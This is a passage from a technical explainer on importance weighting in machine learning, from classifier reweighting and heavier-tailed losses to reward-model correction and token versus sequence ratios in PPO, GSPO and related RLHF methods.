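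These weights depended on the class, as under label shift, but the argument about margins applies to any weights. The length of training is a more important limitation. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, and its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for only three or four epochs, so they would stop while the weights still have an effect.

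### Stopping early and penalising large parameters

Anything that keeps the margins from growing preserves some effect of the weights. In the two-example calculation, stopping at t = 1 leaves the boundary at −0.70. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss also stops the growth, and the final boundary then depends on λ:

- It is −0.69 for λ = 1.
- It is −0.30 for λ = 0.001.
- It is −0.18 for λ = 0.000001.

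The weights are 256 to 1 in all three cases. Byrd and Lipton found this kind of dependence in their networks and objected to it because the strength of the penalty has no obvious connection to the shift the weights should correct. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not restore the effect of the weights, probably because it doesn't penalise large parameters. In a residual network, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's activations), but none without it. Byrd and Lipton could not identify the mechanism.

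A developer can use weighted validation data to choose when to stop training, much as Sugiyama and colleagues chose the exponent for flattened weights. Wang and colleagues kept the version of each network with the best weighted accuracy on held-out examples, which improved the results of weighted training. Held-out examples remain informative even when the training loss is zero, but the weighted accuracy has the usual variance of an importance-weighted estimate.

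### Squared error and changing weights

Squared error has a finite minimum, so margins do not grow without limit, yet the weights can still lose their effect. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain why with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples. ("ERM" is ordinary empirical risk minimisation.) Each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

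−η Σ v_i (f(x_i) − y_i) x_i,

where η is the step size and v_i the weight of example i. The weights affect how far the parameters move along each training input, but the total movement is always a combination of the training inputs. If these inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels. Every weighting that brings the training error to zero must therefore end at the same parameters.

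The argument also covers weights that change during training, provided they settle at positive values, including those in distributionally robust methods, which repeatedly raise the weights of groups with high losses. In a test with six images of handwritten digits and a 784-parameter model, ordinary training, fixed weights and a robust method all converged to the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, where models trained with and without weights make predictions that become identical as the width grows.

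A small penalty doesn't help much in this setting. If the penalised network still has a training risk below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by order √ε in the wide-network limit. The penalty has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the importance weights matter.

Both results assume training to convergence, and very wide networks behave almost like linear models, while ordinary networks may not. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that, with early stopping, reweighting methods have beaten ordinary training on some easy tasks but not significantly in real applications.

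### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues argue that, in classification, the fault lies with the exponential tail of the loss and not with the size of the network. They replace the tail with 1/m^α, which shrinks more slowly. Since

w / m^α = 1 / (m / w^(1/α))^α,

a weight now divides the margin by a constant factor instead of subtracting a constant, and a factor remains important however large the margins become. With α = 1, the margins in the two-example calculation end up in the ratio 256^(1/3) ≈ 6.3, and the boundary stays near −0.73 permanently.

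The cube root also appears in their theory, which concerns two classes that are equally common in deployment but not in training. If one class has τ times as many training examples as the other, weighting by the density ratio gives the rarer class a relative weight of τ. Their guarantee instead requires a weight of about τ³, because the ratio between the two classes' total gradients depends on the cube root of the weight. With this weight, the deployment error can approach zero in high dimensions even when the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8.

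Cubing the weights does the opposite of Shimodaira's flattening. It makes the weighted loss a biased estimate of the deployment risk, but unbiasedness has little value when the training loss is close to zero under every weighting. The best exponent depends on the loss and the training method as well as on P and Q.

Wang and colleagues used images of cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1, and portraits in four groups whose sizes ranged from 1,446 down to 33. They kept training each network after it reached 100% training accuracy, and used ten random seeds. Weights had little effect with the standard log loss. With the heavier-tailed loss, weighted training did significantly better on both data sets, by up to 9 percentage points, and raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 helped further. Early stopping reduced the advantage. The heavier-tailed loss was still significantly better on the cats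 and dogs, but only similar or slightly better on the portraits. Discarding examples from the larger groups was also highly competitive.

### Reward models

In language models, importance weights can be unmanageable even if training preserves their effect. In one common way to train a chatbot, people first compare pairs of its responses. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by assigning each response a score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those the reward model learned from, and the scores can keep rising after the real quality has stopped improving, a problem researchers call overoptimisation.

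Here an input x is a prompt with two responses, and the label y is the preferred response. The old policy's responses follow Q and the current policy's responses follow P. If people would still make the same choice between any given pair, this is covariate shift. The density ratio is also known exactly, unlike in most applications, because a language model computes the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. For a single response, the weight is the product over tokens

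w = Π π_new(token | prompt and earlier tokens) / π_old(token | prompt and earlier tokens),

and the weight of a pair is the product for both responses.

Small changes to each token add up quickly. Suppose the ratio for each token has a second moment of 1.01, so the token's probability typically changes by about 10%. If this holds whatever the earlier tokens were, the second moments multiply, and for a response of 500 tokens

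d2 = 1.01^500 ≈ 145.

A pair of such responses has a second moment of about 21,000, so 100,000 labelled pairs would have an effective sample size of about five. If the second moment per token is 1.02, a single response already has a second moment of about 20,000.

The final layer of a language model gives every token a positive probability, so coverage is formally guaranteed. In practice, however, the new policy may routinely generate responses that the old one would not produce in billions of samples.

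### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses these weights to retrain the reward model without collecting new labels. The paper describes overoptimisation as covariate shift with a reward model that is misspecified because it cannot reproduce human preferences everywhere.

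Their method alternates between training the policy on 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model on the original labelled pairs, weighted towards the current policy. The KL penalty, a standard part of this training, discourages the policy from moving far from a reference model. The reference is normally the original policy, but here each later round uses the policy from the end of the previous round.

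They first tested exact weights on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units. The method came close to the best possible policy in three rounds, while standard training stalled. The test suited importance weighting well because it had few dimensions and the model was too simple to fit the whole reward function.

Exact weights would vary too much to be useful for the language models. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to the largest weight. Their chatbot responses have 106 tokens each, so a pair has 212. If the new policy can raise each token's probability by 10%, a pair can have a weight of 1.1^212, or about 600 million. They created 278,496 labelled pairs, but if the weights had a second moment of 1.05 per token, the effective sample size would be about nine pairs.

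They therefore combine two devices described earlier. The relative weight, with a tenth of the mixture from the new policy, limits each weight to 10. They then raise the result to the power 0.001, so the weight actually used is

(w / (0.9 + 0.1w))^0.001.

No pair can have a weight above 10^0.001 = 1.0023. A pair that is e^40 times less likely under the new policy still has a weight of 0.96, and the weight falls to one half only when w is about 10^−301. This removes the variance and nearly all of the correction. Ackermann and colleagues compare their exponent to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, but for one 106-token response the geometric mean would require an exponent of about 0.009, nine times as large as theirs.

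The policies still improved. The table gives the percentage of responses that a larger reward model preferred to the reference responses. This model stood in for human judges and also supplied the training labels.

| Task and language model | Standard training | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 75.4 |
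| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The first row is an average over three seeds, and the other rows are single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the judgments for Pythia 1B summaries, the figure rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights probably do not account for much of this. In a separate comparison with one seed, standard training scored 59.6%. Changing the reference for the KL penalty, with the original reward model and no weights, raised the score to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three, so about two thirds of the total gain came without reweighting.

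The remainder combines the effects of the weights and of training a fresh reward model. A fresh model could help even with equal weights, because the policy may have learned to exploit particular errors of the old one. Ackermann and colleagues report no run with an exponent of 0, which would separate the two effects. Their runs with exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, without the relative weight, scored 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. A pair with log w = 40 has a weight of 1.04 at the lowest exponent and 3.3 at the highest, yet the scores show no trend. All four runs beat standard training, which scored 64.4%, so the whole procedure works in these tests, but the contribution of the weights is unknown.

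Results can also improve when the weights are incorrect. Weighted Preference Optimization, a baseline in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, trains a language model directly on preference pairs and weights each pair by the current model's probability of producing it. It does not divide by the old policy's probability, so its weights are correct only if the old policy produced all responses equally often. It beat the unweighted version in three of their six settings and lost in the other three.

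### Token and sequence ratios in policy updates

The same ratios appear in the reinforcement learning step. Generating responses is slow, so developers usually take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that generated the responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that importance sampling corrects for this mismatch.

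The shift is much smaller than for reward models, because the next batch comes from the updated policy. Even so, the exact ratio for a long response is too variable, and practical methods use substitutes. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, computes a separate ratio r for each token and clips it. With A for the advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected, the objective for a token is

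min(r A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where clip(…) replaces r by the nearer limit whenever it falls outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If A is positive and r exceeds 1 + ε, the expression is constant, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. Ordinary clipping would keep the example at the capped weight, but this version drops it from the update. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes hard clipping as a common way to reduce variance, and reviews newer methods that reduce the influence of large ratios gradually.

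Weighting each token by its own ratio introduces a bias even before any clipping. When the reward depends on the whole response, the exact weight for every token is the ratio for the whole response. A token's own ratio leaves out how the probabilities of the other tokens changed. If every token in a 500-token response has become 2% more likely, the response is about 20,000 times as likely, but each token gets a weight of 1.02.

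*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), or GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response and clips responses instead of tokens. To keep this ratio manageable, it takes the geometric mean of the token ratios,

s = (r_1 × r_2 × … × r_T)^(1/T),

where T is the number of tokens. If one token in a 500-token response becomes ten times as likely and the others don't change, s is only 1.005. Without the exponent, a few tokens could cause huge swings in the ratio, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges.

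The exponent 1/T flattens the weight as Shimodaira's method does, but the exponent varies with the length of the response, and for long responses it removes almost the entire correction. If every token becomes 2% more likely, the exact weight is 1.2 for a response of 10 tokens and about 400 million for one of 1,000 tokens, but s is 1.02 for both. The bias therefore grows with the length of the response. However, s still measures the average change per token, which is useful for deciding when a response has moved too far from the old policy.

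*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tests whether GSPO needs the importance weights. It compares a near-copy of GSPO with a version that keeps the clipping but removes the weights, using both to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. The two learning curves mostly overlap. The paper hypothesizes that clipping helps by limiting how far the policy moves, and that the weights are probably not essential. The evidence is preliminary, from one model and one data set, but it is consistent with the calculation that most of the removed weights should have been close to 1.

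*HISPO* (2026) raises a different objection to GSPO, that using a single factor for the whole response treats a long chain of reasoning as one unit. It divides responses into segments instead. A segment's ratio includes more of the relevant changes than a single token's ratio, but it also multiplies more terms, so choosing the segment length again means trading bias against variance.
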